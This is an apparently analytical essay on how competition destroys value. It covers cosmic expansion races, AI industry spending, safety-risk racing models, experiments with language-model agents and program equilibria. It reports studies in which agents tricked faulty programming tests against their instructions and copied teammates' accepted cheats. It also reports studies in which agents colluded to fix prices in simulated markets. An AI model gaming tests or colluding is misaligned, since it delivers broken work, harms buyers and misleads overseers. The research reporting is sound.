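Small handicaps can have large effects if they last. Suppose altruists and pure growers each start with half of all wealth. The altruists spend a little on good lives each year, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while the growers' wealth grows by 3 per cent. After 100 years the altruists hold 27 per cent of all wealth, and after 500 years they hold less than 1 per cent.

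But altruists could postpone their spending. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the strategy-stealing assumption, under which actors with any values can copy the best competitive strategy and so keep their share of resources. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in some board games cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Under this assumption, altruists who reinvest everything until growth ends still have half of the resources, and can then spend them all on good lives.

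People who care mainly about the present won't save everything for the distant future, so they start with a smaller stake in it. Suppose people own 60 per cent of the world's wealth and save half of it for the distant future, while AI systems with other goals own 40 per cent and save it all. People then own 30/70, or 43 per cent, of the savings. If both sides invest equally well from then on, that share stays the same. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, but critics point out that it could still be very large.

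Other handicaps could continue for as long as the competition does:

- People with moral constraints may refuse to lie, steal or exploit others when their rivals do so.
- Some may have to protect human bodies, which are fragile and give an enemy something to threaten.
- The most productive kind of worker may suffer, which matters only to an employer who cares.
- Careful people may stop to reflect on what they want while others launch their probes.

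None of these factors always favours the worse side, since a cruel civilisation could also have rules it refuses to break or something fragile to protect. The assumption is most plausible for actors who judge actions only by their long-run results, because they can adopt any strategy that works.

### Rivals who only want to consume

Even an actor with no such scruples may be unable to copy a "locust", futurists' word for an agent that wants to grow and consume as fast as possible and has no further purpose for what it takes. An agent that wants paperclips is easier to deal with. It wants to save galaxies for making paperclips, so it would welcome a deal with altruists not to burn them. A locust would not, because it wants the burning itself. If locusts also liked building weapons, altruists could not escape an arms race with them by treaty either.

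A pure locust is an extreme case, chosen from all imaginable sets of values to make bargaining fail. Somebody would have to create it, or competition would have to produce it gradually, which is easier to believe. Agents need resources and power for almost any goal, and those that come to value them for their own sake may gain an advantage over those that stop acquiring them once they have enough.

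Preventing anyone from creating locusts, or stopping locusts from growing powerful, could require a great deal of surveillance and control over what kinds of minds people may build. An authority strong enough to do that might become a tyranny or prevent useful change. These measures could therefore destroy much of what they were meant to protect, so whether they are worth the risk depends on how much damage the locusts would do.

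A world of locusts might also contain something of value. The locusts might keep learning and changing instead of settling into a dull routine. They would have to be intelligent to build starships and defeat rivals, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. But nobody understands consciousness well enough to rely on this, and conscious locusts could suffer.

### Why patient altruists might lose little

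The strongest reply to the locust problem is that altruists can expand at nearly full speed and use their resources for good lives afterwards. Their probes must already carry plans for factories, star maps and software that can run a new colony. Instructions to eventually start making people happy would add very little. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be less than four days behind after a journey of 10 billion light-years. That figure is a guess, but chance differences between journeys would far exceed even a delay many times longer.

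The expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how long civilisations can compete to settle new space. Without that limit, even a tiny handicap would matter. Sandberg puts the farthest reachable distance at about 15 billion light-years. Settlers who travelled at 99 per cent of light speed and stopped often to regain speed could reach about 97 per cent of the volume within that distance, so a civilisation without rivals would gain little by going faster.

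To keep up, altruists would burn a galaxy as readily as locusts if doing so secured two more. But if burning it saved only 0.8 of a galaxy from the locusts, they would keep it and be 0.2 better off. They would therefore stop burning fuel as the last reachable galaxies filled up, because there would be no new ones to reach first. The locusts would still waste whatever they took, but altruists who held half of the frontier could end up with nearly half of the settled universe.

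This plan works only if the altruists' values survive for billions of years. Computers can protect information much better than living cells. If a stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of error, keeping three separate copies and taking the majority reduces that chance to about three in a trillion. But accurate copying does not guarantee that distant colonies will interpret their instructions in the same way, or that the original instructions were wise.

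The altruists also need enough resources at the start, because a richer rival could reach every target before them, whatever either side valued. And they must be able to hold what they settle, or they will have to keep putting resources into weapons and never get to create the good lives.

### What competition has already produced

Competition does not always remove what people value, since it also produced the creatures that value it. Humans evolved under the Malthusian pressure that Bostrom and Alexander fear, and so did many other animals that form friendships, care for their young and play.

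Affection, play, curiosity and anger have competitive uses. Animals that help each other can defeat a loner, and affection makes them more likely to help. They learn skills through play and curiosity. Anger leads them to punish cheats, which makes cooperation safer. Later, societies turned such feelings into ideas like justice and duty, which allowed larger groups to work together.

Variety can survive competition. Many plankton species live in the same water and need similar nutrients and light. If one becomes very common, other organisms gain by specialising in eating or infecting it, which gives rarer species an advantage.

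Cooperation of this kind requires that the parties have something to gain from each other and can communicate, remember who cheated and punish them. Suppose two traders each earn 3 per round from honest dealing. A trader who cheats gets 5 once, after which trade stops and both earn 1 per round from other work. Honesty earns at least as much as cheating only if the chance of another round, after each round, is at least 50 per cent. Strangers who meet only once don't have this reason to be honest.

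Power must also be roughly equal. The strongest party may still need allies, because the others can combine against it. But if it is stronger than all of them together, it can take what it wants.

A less obvious condition is that nobody can work out all the consequences of their actions. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't tell in each case whether they would get away with breaking them. An AI that could tell would have less use for a conscience, though it might still cooperate whenever it benefited from doing so.

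Advanced AIs might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could have excellent memories and perhaps inspect one another's code, which would make cheating harder. But if they could merge, or copy themselves so quickly that one became dominant, they might have little need for partners.

This history shows that something of value can survive fierce competition. It is weaker evidence that AIs would develop affection or play, because those traits evolved in animals with helpless young and limited knowledge of one another's minds. With better monitoring, agents that feel nothing could even cooperate perfectly. Cooperation also doesn't protect those who have nothing to offer, and loyalty within a group may make it more effective at destroying its neighbours.

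### Where a loss of 20 per cent comes from

Much of the disagreement about locusts comes down to whether settlers could defend what they reach first. In an online discussion, one commenter put the chance that defence would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and the expected loss from taking no precautions against locusts at about 20 per cent of the future's value. If p is the chance that defence has the advantage, the calculation is

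expected loss = p × (loss if defence has the advantage) + (1 − p) × (loss if it does not)

If p is 80 per cent, and locusts destroy nothing in the first case and everything in the second, the loss is 20 per cent. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Chance that defence has the advantage | Loss if it does | Loss if it does not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
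| 95% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 30% | 100% | 44% |

The last row allows for locusts that reach 30 per cent of the resources before anyone else. A strong defence would protect the locusts' territory too, so the original estimate is too low unless they start with very little, but it would be too high if locusts are unlikely to exist.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, since nobody has fought a war between stars and there is no record of how often defenders win. The commenter reasoned that an attacker has to send a large force over a great distance, while a defender can prepare at home. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader worse off than before. But that threat would not deter a locust that was happy to see the resources destroyed.

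Defence may also take a lot of resources. The most efficient structures, such as huge mirrors around a star, may be too fragile to survive an attack or too slow to dodge one. An article in Nautilus uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the same line of argument, rejects its picture of mutual fear as largely flawed and warns that taking it seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

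Some attacks might not be aimed at winning resources. Physicists have considered whether empty space could collapse into a different state, a process called vacuum decay. The collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who gave the 80 per cent figure treated this danger separately and put the chance that somebody could cause it at perhaps 40 per cent. If that is right, even a small group could do more damage than an army of locusts. The 20 per cent does not include this risk.

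## Evidence from AI developers and AI agents

Companies already compete to build advanced AI, and researchers have begun to run contests between AI agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions and act on them.

### Is AI investment an all-pay auction?

People often call the competition between AI companies an arms race. The strongest version of this claim treats the competition as an all-pay auction for the advanced AI market, in which the losers recover nothing they spent. Equal rivals would then together spend, on average, as much as the market is worth to the winner, so most of the money now going into AI would be wasted.

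Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion of capital in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Four of these five companies spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*).

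None of these figures is a dissipation ratio, because nobody knows what the prize is worth. Suppose the AI market will earn its winners $1 trillion a year forever, before subtracting this investment. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the prize is worth $20 trillion today, and the $3 trillion of commitments is 15 per cent of it. If the market will earn only $150 billion a year, the same commitments use up the whole prize. Much of the spending also pays for making a product, and that part isn't a bid in a contest just because competitors spend on the same things.

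Customers are using much of the new capacity. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48 per cent, and the company said it still could not meet demand. Data centres also keep some of their value when their owner falls behind, unlike a losing bid in an all-pay auction. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, although both compete with it.

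Research looks more like an all-pay bid, since a company that discovers a method second may gain little from it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training, and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most research computing goes to experiments, artificial training data and models that companies never release. Companies keep many of those results secret, so they probably repeat much of one another's work.

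As a rough ceiling, this duplication took less than a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of that computing. If all five divided their computing as Anthropic did, their research took up to 30 per cent of the world total. If they also did identical research in equal amounts, four-fifths of it was duplication. The true share should be lower, because the five do not all try the same ideas. But the estimate applies one company's accounts to all of them, and the leading developers' share of computing is growing.

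The benefit of being first may also be small. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The leaders' extra effort may therefore give most users new abilities only a few months sooner, though the followers would probably take longer if they had no leaders to learn from.

Investors' losses are a poor measure of waste. According to the technology site OODA Loop, OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on research computing in 2028 and to burn through $85 billion of cash that year. Some of that money is a transfer to users. If a service costs a company $100 to provide, is worth $80 to users and sells for $50, investors lose $50 and users gain $30, so society loses only $20.

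Revenue can also overstate the value of AI. A trader or a lobbyist may pay for AI mainly to beat rivals who have bought it too, and that spending looks the same in the accounts as any other.

### Competing by taking risks

AI developers can also compete by being less careful, which may require no spending. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers that each decide how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser limits make the technology more powerful, but beyond an unknown threshold it causes a disaster for everyone. If no disaster happens, the developers compete in a Tullock contest, where the looseness of a developer's limits takes the place of spending.

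Each developer's payoff is π for winning, 0 for losing and −1 for a disaster. The least careful developer determines the risk for all of them. A developer with tighter limits can therefore loosen them to match without increasing the risk, so all the developers end up with the same limits. They stop loosening their limits when the extra risk outweighs the better chance of winning.

Suppose the chance of disaster rises in proportion to how loose the limits are. With two developers, the lowest risk that can last is

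rπ/(rπ + 4 + 2π)

where r is the decisiveness of the contest. If winning is worth a tenth of what a disaster costs, and r = 3, the risk is 6.7 per cent. Each developer then expects 0.93 × 0.05 − 0.067 = −0.02. If both had kept to completely safe limits, each would expect to gain 0.05. A single developer would take no risk at all, since it would win anyway.

| Number of developers | Risk of disaster, r = 3 | Risk of disaster, r = 30 |
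|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Polborn's formula gives lower risks for more than two developers, such as 21 per cent for ten at r = 30. But it is based only on whether a developer would gain by loosening its limits very slightly. At a risk of 21 per cent, a developer that loosened its limits by a tenth would raise the risk to 23 per cent, but its chance of winning would rise from 10 to 66 per cent. The risk has to reach 34 per cent before a developer no longer gains from such a step.

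More rivals still make this race safer, because a small lead is less likely to beat all of them, while a disaster is just as bad for each developer. However, *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that extra teams can increase the danger in a model where the first team to succeed ends the race and only that team's precautions matter. The danger in that model also grows when teams know more about one another's progress.

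Polborn's result also depends on newcomers being no keener to win than the developers already in the race, because the developer that values winning most sets the level of risk for everyone. If one of ten developers values winning at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the risk at r = 3 is 13 per cent, twice as high as in a race between two developers that both value it at 0.1. A larger field is more likely to include a developer that values winning this highly.

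Here d is zero in the loss identity because loosening the limits uses no resources. The whole loss is outside harm, h, and none of it would appear in company accounts until the disaster happened. The developers in the model consider only the harm a disaster would do to them. Real developers who did the same would take more risk than the public would want, even without a rival. The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of r and π.

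### Proposals to slow the race

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

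In Polborn's model, every developer would gain from a limit that all of them obeyed, but in practice they would have to agree on what to limit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. Fishing crews responded to catch limits in a similar way, by racing to fill the quota before anyone else.

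An agreement might also break competition law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

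The subscribers' worry is reasonable even if their legal case is weak. A slower race could reduce duplicated research and the risk of disaster, but customers would wait longer for better models. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also find it easier to fix prices.

### How language models bid

There is little direct evidence on how much AI agents spend in contests. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published comparisons of humans and language models in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

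We can calculate the dissipation ratio, d, for one experiment. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2, with each share proportional to the bid. This is a Tullock contest at r = 1. The agents ran on Gemini Pro, a Google model from early 2026. When the instructions told them to think only about the current round, they settled at the equilibrium, where each bids 0.5 and d is 50 per cent. With different instructions and ten rounds, they bid 0.1 and 0.2 in one round, so d was 15 per cent in that round. In laboratory contests between pairs of people, d is about 75 per cent.

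The second set of instructions nearly told the agents what to do. It explained that both would gain by lowering their bids together, and suggested starting with a low bid and punishing an opponent who took advantage. Agents in larger groups failed to cooperate when they could see only the total of everyone's bids. In a related game about how much to produce, one agent began cheating its partner in the ninth of ten rounds and played purely for itself in the last. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out a plan to avoid waste, but it doesn't show that they would think of one themselves.

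Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran all-pay auctions in which three bidders used a GPT-4-class model, long outdated. Each bidder was told its value for the prize, a random amount between $0 and $99. Of the 225 bids, 95 per cent were below the bidder's value, and bids tended to be lower than in the three other kinds of auction tested.

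That does not show unusual restraint, because the equilibrium bid is always below the bidder's value. A bidder with a value of $50 should bid about $8.50, and one with a value of $99 should bid $66. In equilibrium, the three bidders together spend an average of two-thirds of what the prize is worth to the winner. Shah and colleagues do not report the models' total spending, so we can't tell whether it was above or below the equilibrium level.

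Their later tests suggest newer models may bid more accurately. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly at the equilibrium in ordinary sealed-bid auctions. People typically bid too much in some of the same auctions, while most of the models that made errors bid too little. If this also held in contests, such models would spend less than the heavy overbidding in human experiments implies.

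*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports three tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by visiting it more often than the opponent. More than 200 people took part, and they filled all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included language models. Because everyone had the same fixed budget, the tournaments compared skill but did not measure dissipation. The results are also limited to entries from autumn 2025.

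### Cartels, failed bargains and copied cheating

Agents that avoid a wasteful contest may harm others in doing so. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an online post, describes a simulated market with three buyers and three sellers, all run by language models from mid-2025. Each agent was instructed to maximise its profit and could send messages, but the instructions did not mention cooperation. Agents from every major developer used the messages to fix prices or take turns winning. Another AI model rated, out of 10, how clearly the agents in each game broke competition law. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19 per cent for one version of Grok 3 to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

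Price fixing mostly transfers money from buyers to sellers. It also destroys value by preventing some trades, but the post does not measure that loss. The ratings also depend on one AI judge. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) is more systematic and includes a pricing test that scores how far models collude or compete. Across all its tests, models released up to November 2025 generally made more consistent choices than older ones, which is another reason not to rely on results from old models.

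Bargaining can fail too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models in this game with sums from $10 to $10,000. The average offer ranged from 7.5 per cent of the money for GPT-5 mini to 68 per cent for a small Llama model.

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that all the models gave up a large share of the payoff they could have had. But their measure includes only the proposer's payoff, so a generous offer counts as a loss. If a proposer could have kept $7.50 of $10 and instead offers an even split, the other player gets the missing $2.50, and value is destroyed only if that player refuses the offer.

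One of the DeepSeek models shows how that could happen. When it advised a person dealing with an AI, it recommended offering about 10 per cent. When it was the AI receiving a person's offer, it demanded between 13 and 27 per cent, depending on the sum. If the model had been on both sides, every bargain would have failed and all the money would have been lost. However, Araujo and Uhlig collected offers and demands separately, so no such bargains took place. Most of the models were also small.

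*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents that work together. Its models are much newer than most of those in the other experiments. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by writing code that tricked it, which their instructions forbade.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model Vaid tested, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where one agent always cheated, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12 per cent.

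Agents do not always cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. None of the 3,055 agents in the network experiment cheated on the second problem.

These agents were teammates with no prize to fight over, so the study does not measure dissipation. It is relevant to outside harm, because people who rely on the tests would get code that does not work. It also suggests that catching a cheat may not be enough if other agents can see how it was done. Agents competing for a contract might have more reason to copy a cheat, but Vaid did not test this.

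### When AI makes it cheap to enter

AI can also make contests between people easier to enter. As with the bids for the ferry route, cheaper entry saves each contestant money but attracts more contestants, so the total loss may not fall.

Something similar may be happening at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its recent editions drew about 800 submissions, while its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. The organisers write in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. If the conference had room for 200 papers, the average chance of acceptance would fall from 25 to 12 per cent. If each paper needed three reviews, reviewers would write about 5,000 instead of 2,400, so the contest would create extra work for people outside it.

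More submissions are not necessarily wasteful. AI has helped researchers prove important new theorems, and a good paper is useful even if the conference rejects it. Nobody has yet published a breakdown of how many of the extra papers are worth reading.

The new rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions and their authors' names public, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Without these rules, the total might have been even higher. The video restores some of the effort of entering, and that effort is useful because it tests whether the authors understand their results. Hiring committees face the same problem. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theorists wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones.

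Grant and job applications show signs of the same pressure. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health announced a limit of six applications a year for each lead scientist. Some scientists had submitted very large numbers, in one case more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI tools had written some of the applications. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that job applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 per cent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. AI tools probably contributed to the rise, but a weaker job market may have too.

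Applications partly signal ability, and theoretical models differ on how much effort this wastes. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) considers tournaments in which the strongest signal wins. As the number of equally able rivals grows, their combined effort uses up nearly all of the prize's value, even if each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. But in a Tullock contest where effort gets harder in the same way, luck also affects who wins, so the rivals keep part of the prize's value.

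AI may instead make a signal so easy to produce that it is no longer informative. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this in 2025 with data from Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs. Before AI writing tools arrived, employers would pay more for workers who had tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. Using a model, Galdin and Silbert predicted that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Applicants would, however, save the time they used to spend on writing.

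## Whether past loss rates carry over to a world of many advanced AIs

Anyone who uses past losses to predict how much value rivalry among AIs will destroy has to assume that certain features of past contests caused those losses, and that AI rivalry will have the same features.

Some of these features come from the rules of a contest and others from the players. In laboratory raffles, pairs of people together spend about 75 per cent of the prize's value. In equilibrium, any two equal rivals who want only to maximise their average gain would spend 50 per cent, so that part should apply to AIs with the same aim. The other 25 percentage points come from people making mistakes or enjoying winning, and AIs might do neither.

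One objection is that no past contest resembles one among advanced AIs. Fishing crews, firms and soybean plants cannot copy themselves in minutes or read one another's plans, as advanced AIs might. One extrapolation from history can already be checked. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cites a projection of past growth trends that gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years. World output was actually growing by about 3 per cent a year at that time, which doubles it in a little over 20 years.

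The mechanisms behind past losses are a better guide to a world of many AIs than average loss rates are. Barkan (2024) argues in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* that economists should use quantitative models to explore the changes AI may bring, because no data on them exist. World fisheries show a 97 per cent loss because each newcomer ignores the catch it takes from others. That mechanism applies to any self-interested actor, although we can learn little about AIs from the figure itself. Quantitative models of AI's effects predict the direction of a change better than its size, because nobody knows the right inputs.

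AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* notes that no known case of destructive competition has been bad enough to threaten humanity. This is weak reassurance, because if competition had destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to record it.

### Seven features that AI could change

| Feature | How AI could raise the loss | How AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|
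| Number of rivals and cost of entry | Cheap copies let many more contestants enter | Copies with one owner act as a single contestant |
| Decisiveness of small leads | Slightly better software can win a whole market | Better forecasts persuade likely losers to stay out |
| Inequality between rivals | Followers copy the leader, and close rivals spend more | One AI gets so far ahead that few challenge it |
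| Share of value open to contest | Machines replace workers and are easier to seize | Encryption makes stolen machines and data useless |
| Security of property | Attackers find weak points before owners repair them | Owners find and repair nearly all weak points |
| Commitments | Threats become binding | Promises become binding |
| Speed of copying | A growing population of AIs absorbs gains within years | Skills spread without repeated training |

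In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out that developers can spread the cost of training an AI over millions of copies. Entering a contest may then cost almost nothing. In one of their examples, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The user gains a little, but other diners can't get a table.

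A million copies of an AI may amount to fewer than a million rivals, though. An online post, *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, suggests that AIs could pass on skills by copying parts of their software, and coordinate without contracts. Groups of such AIs would reduce spending as military alliances do, by leaving fewer rivals. One commenter questions whether AIs that keep learning after release could still share skills so easily.

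Even AIs with different owners might compete less hard if they run on the same model. Each could reason that if it bids low, the other probably will too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

A large lead also reduces spending. In an all-pay auction between one rival that values the prize at 100 and another that values it at 10, the two together spend an average of 5.5. AI Impacts adds that better information about who is ahead can discourage racing, because rivals keep spending only if the outcome is in some doubt. In the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, however, such information made the race more dangerous. Leads may be short, as they have recently been among AI developers.

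### Copying, wages and the surplus

Hanson worked out in 2001 what happens to wages when machines can replace workers. In the model, output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour includes both people and any machines intelligent enough to do their jobs.

While intelligent machines are expensive, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once a machine costs less than the worker it could replace, investors build more of them until another one would earn only what it costs. The yearly wage is then

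(I + δ) × P

where P is the price of a machine, I is the interest rate and δ is the yearly rate at which the price falls. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10 per cent and the price halves every two years, so δ is about 35 per cent. The wage is then about $45,000. Two years later it is half that, for people as well as machines, and it can keep falling until people cannot live on it.

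In Hanson's example, annual output growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of workers, nearly all of them machines, more than doubles every year, and output per worker halves every two years. These Malthusian dynamics are much faster than those in England, where incomes probably took more than a century to lose half of a gain.

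Total output keeps growing as wages fall, so the fall in wages is not itself a loss of surplus. The gains go to the owners of machines and other capital. If people kept a constant share of that capital, their average income would rise by more than 40 per cent a year while wages collapsed, though some people might own very little of it. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save, and find that automation raises growth but makes incomes more unequal.

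Wages could also survive if customers insisted on being served by a person. If human labour's weight in production fell from 25 to 5 per cent instead of to zero, output would double every 27 months, and wages would rise with output per person.

The model assumes that ownership is secure. If it isn't, replacing workers with machines probably raises the contested share, s, because an invader may be able to keep a captured data centre running, whereas the engineers at a captured office may have fled.

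Hanson's model also doesn't identify who receives the rent, which in his example is the 23 per cent of output not paid to labour or capital. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek consider whether land or energy could eventually limit growth. If so, the owners of the scarce resource could collect much of the surplus, and rivals would have a strong reason to fight over that resource.

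### Attack and defence

Whether rivals can seize one another's property also affects how many of them survive. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a powerful AI that wants to disable every later one before it can defend itself. The first AI succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AI arrives 15 days after the first. The second AI survives because its defence is ready on day 18, before the first can attack. If the second instead arrives after 60 days and an attack takes only 6 to prepare, the first can attack before the second has time to prepare a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that, unless the AIs fought long wars, humanity would probably be safer with several powerful AIs, because some might share human values.

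History gives only limited guidance on that exception. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* reports that wars are more common when power is spread among many states, but that these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers.

Better technology does not consistently favour attackers or defenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggesting that cyberattackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may have it when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, and an attacker needs one that the defender has missed. The attack succeeds 61 per cent of the time if that chance is 10 per cent, 94 per cent of the time if it is 50 per cent, and 9 per cent of the time if it is 99 per cent. Better AI could therefore make property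 less secure before it makes it more secure.

### Programs that read each other

Fearon attributed some wars to promises that neither side could trust. AIs might solve this problem by showing each other their code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts, and neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

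Suppose two sides each earn 3 if both disarm and 1 if both arm. If only one side arms, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Normally both would arm. But each could submit a program that disarms if the other side's program is identical to it, and otherwise arms. Both would then earn 3. A side that submitted any other program would face an armed opponent and earn at most 1.

This arrangement is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, even an extra comment in one program's code would make the other treat it as an enemy. In a more tolerant design, described in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate.

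*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain takes 20 steps on average to end. With three players, each simulation can start nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations may grow out of control.

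Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. Almost any outcome that gives each side more than it could secure alone can be a program equilibrium, however unequal or wasteful. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that some programs cooperate when one would expect them to fight, and others do the opposite. It also presents designs that reward cooperation without being open to exploitation.

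According to Hammond and colleagues, nobody has yet found a practical use for this kind of mutual inspection. Today's AIs depend on billions of numbers that even their developers struggle to interpret, so reading an AI's code may reveal little about what it will do. The evidence from present agents is mixed. Those tested by Yao and colleagues tended to cooperate if given the opportunity, while *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that cooperative agents could compete in one game but lost out to selfish ones in another.

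### Cheap bargaining and who can claim a share

AIs could also settle disputes without reading each other's code. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little time or money, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal that left both better off. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines AI agents making millions of such deals for their users. For example, a delivery lorry's agent would see a higher charge for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or choose another route.

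*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, also predicts that AI agents will greatly reduce the costs of doing business. In a plan for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already making it much cheaper to find partners, negotiate with them and enforce agreements.

Two firms that would each spend 25 on lobbying for the ferry route could instead agree to share its value of 100, which would save 50. But if anyone can demand a share, more claimants will come forward. Suppose a credible claim costs 1 to prepare and claimants share the prize equally. A hundred will come forward, and together they will spend the whole 100 on preparing their claims. The lobbying contest with the same entry cost also used up 100, so cheap bargaining saves nothing unless something limits who can claim.

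Somebody therefore has to decide who owns what before the bargaining starts. Krier accepts this and leaves it to law and democratic politics. The plan also needs a state to enforce contracts and to stop people whom no payment would deter, such as a terrorist with a deadly virus. A government strong enough to do that can also break its own promises, and Krier offers only partial remedies, such as automated audits.

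Private information, one of the reasons Fearon gives for war, is another obstacle. Hammond and colleagues argue that more capable AIs would not necessarily overcome it.

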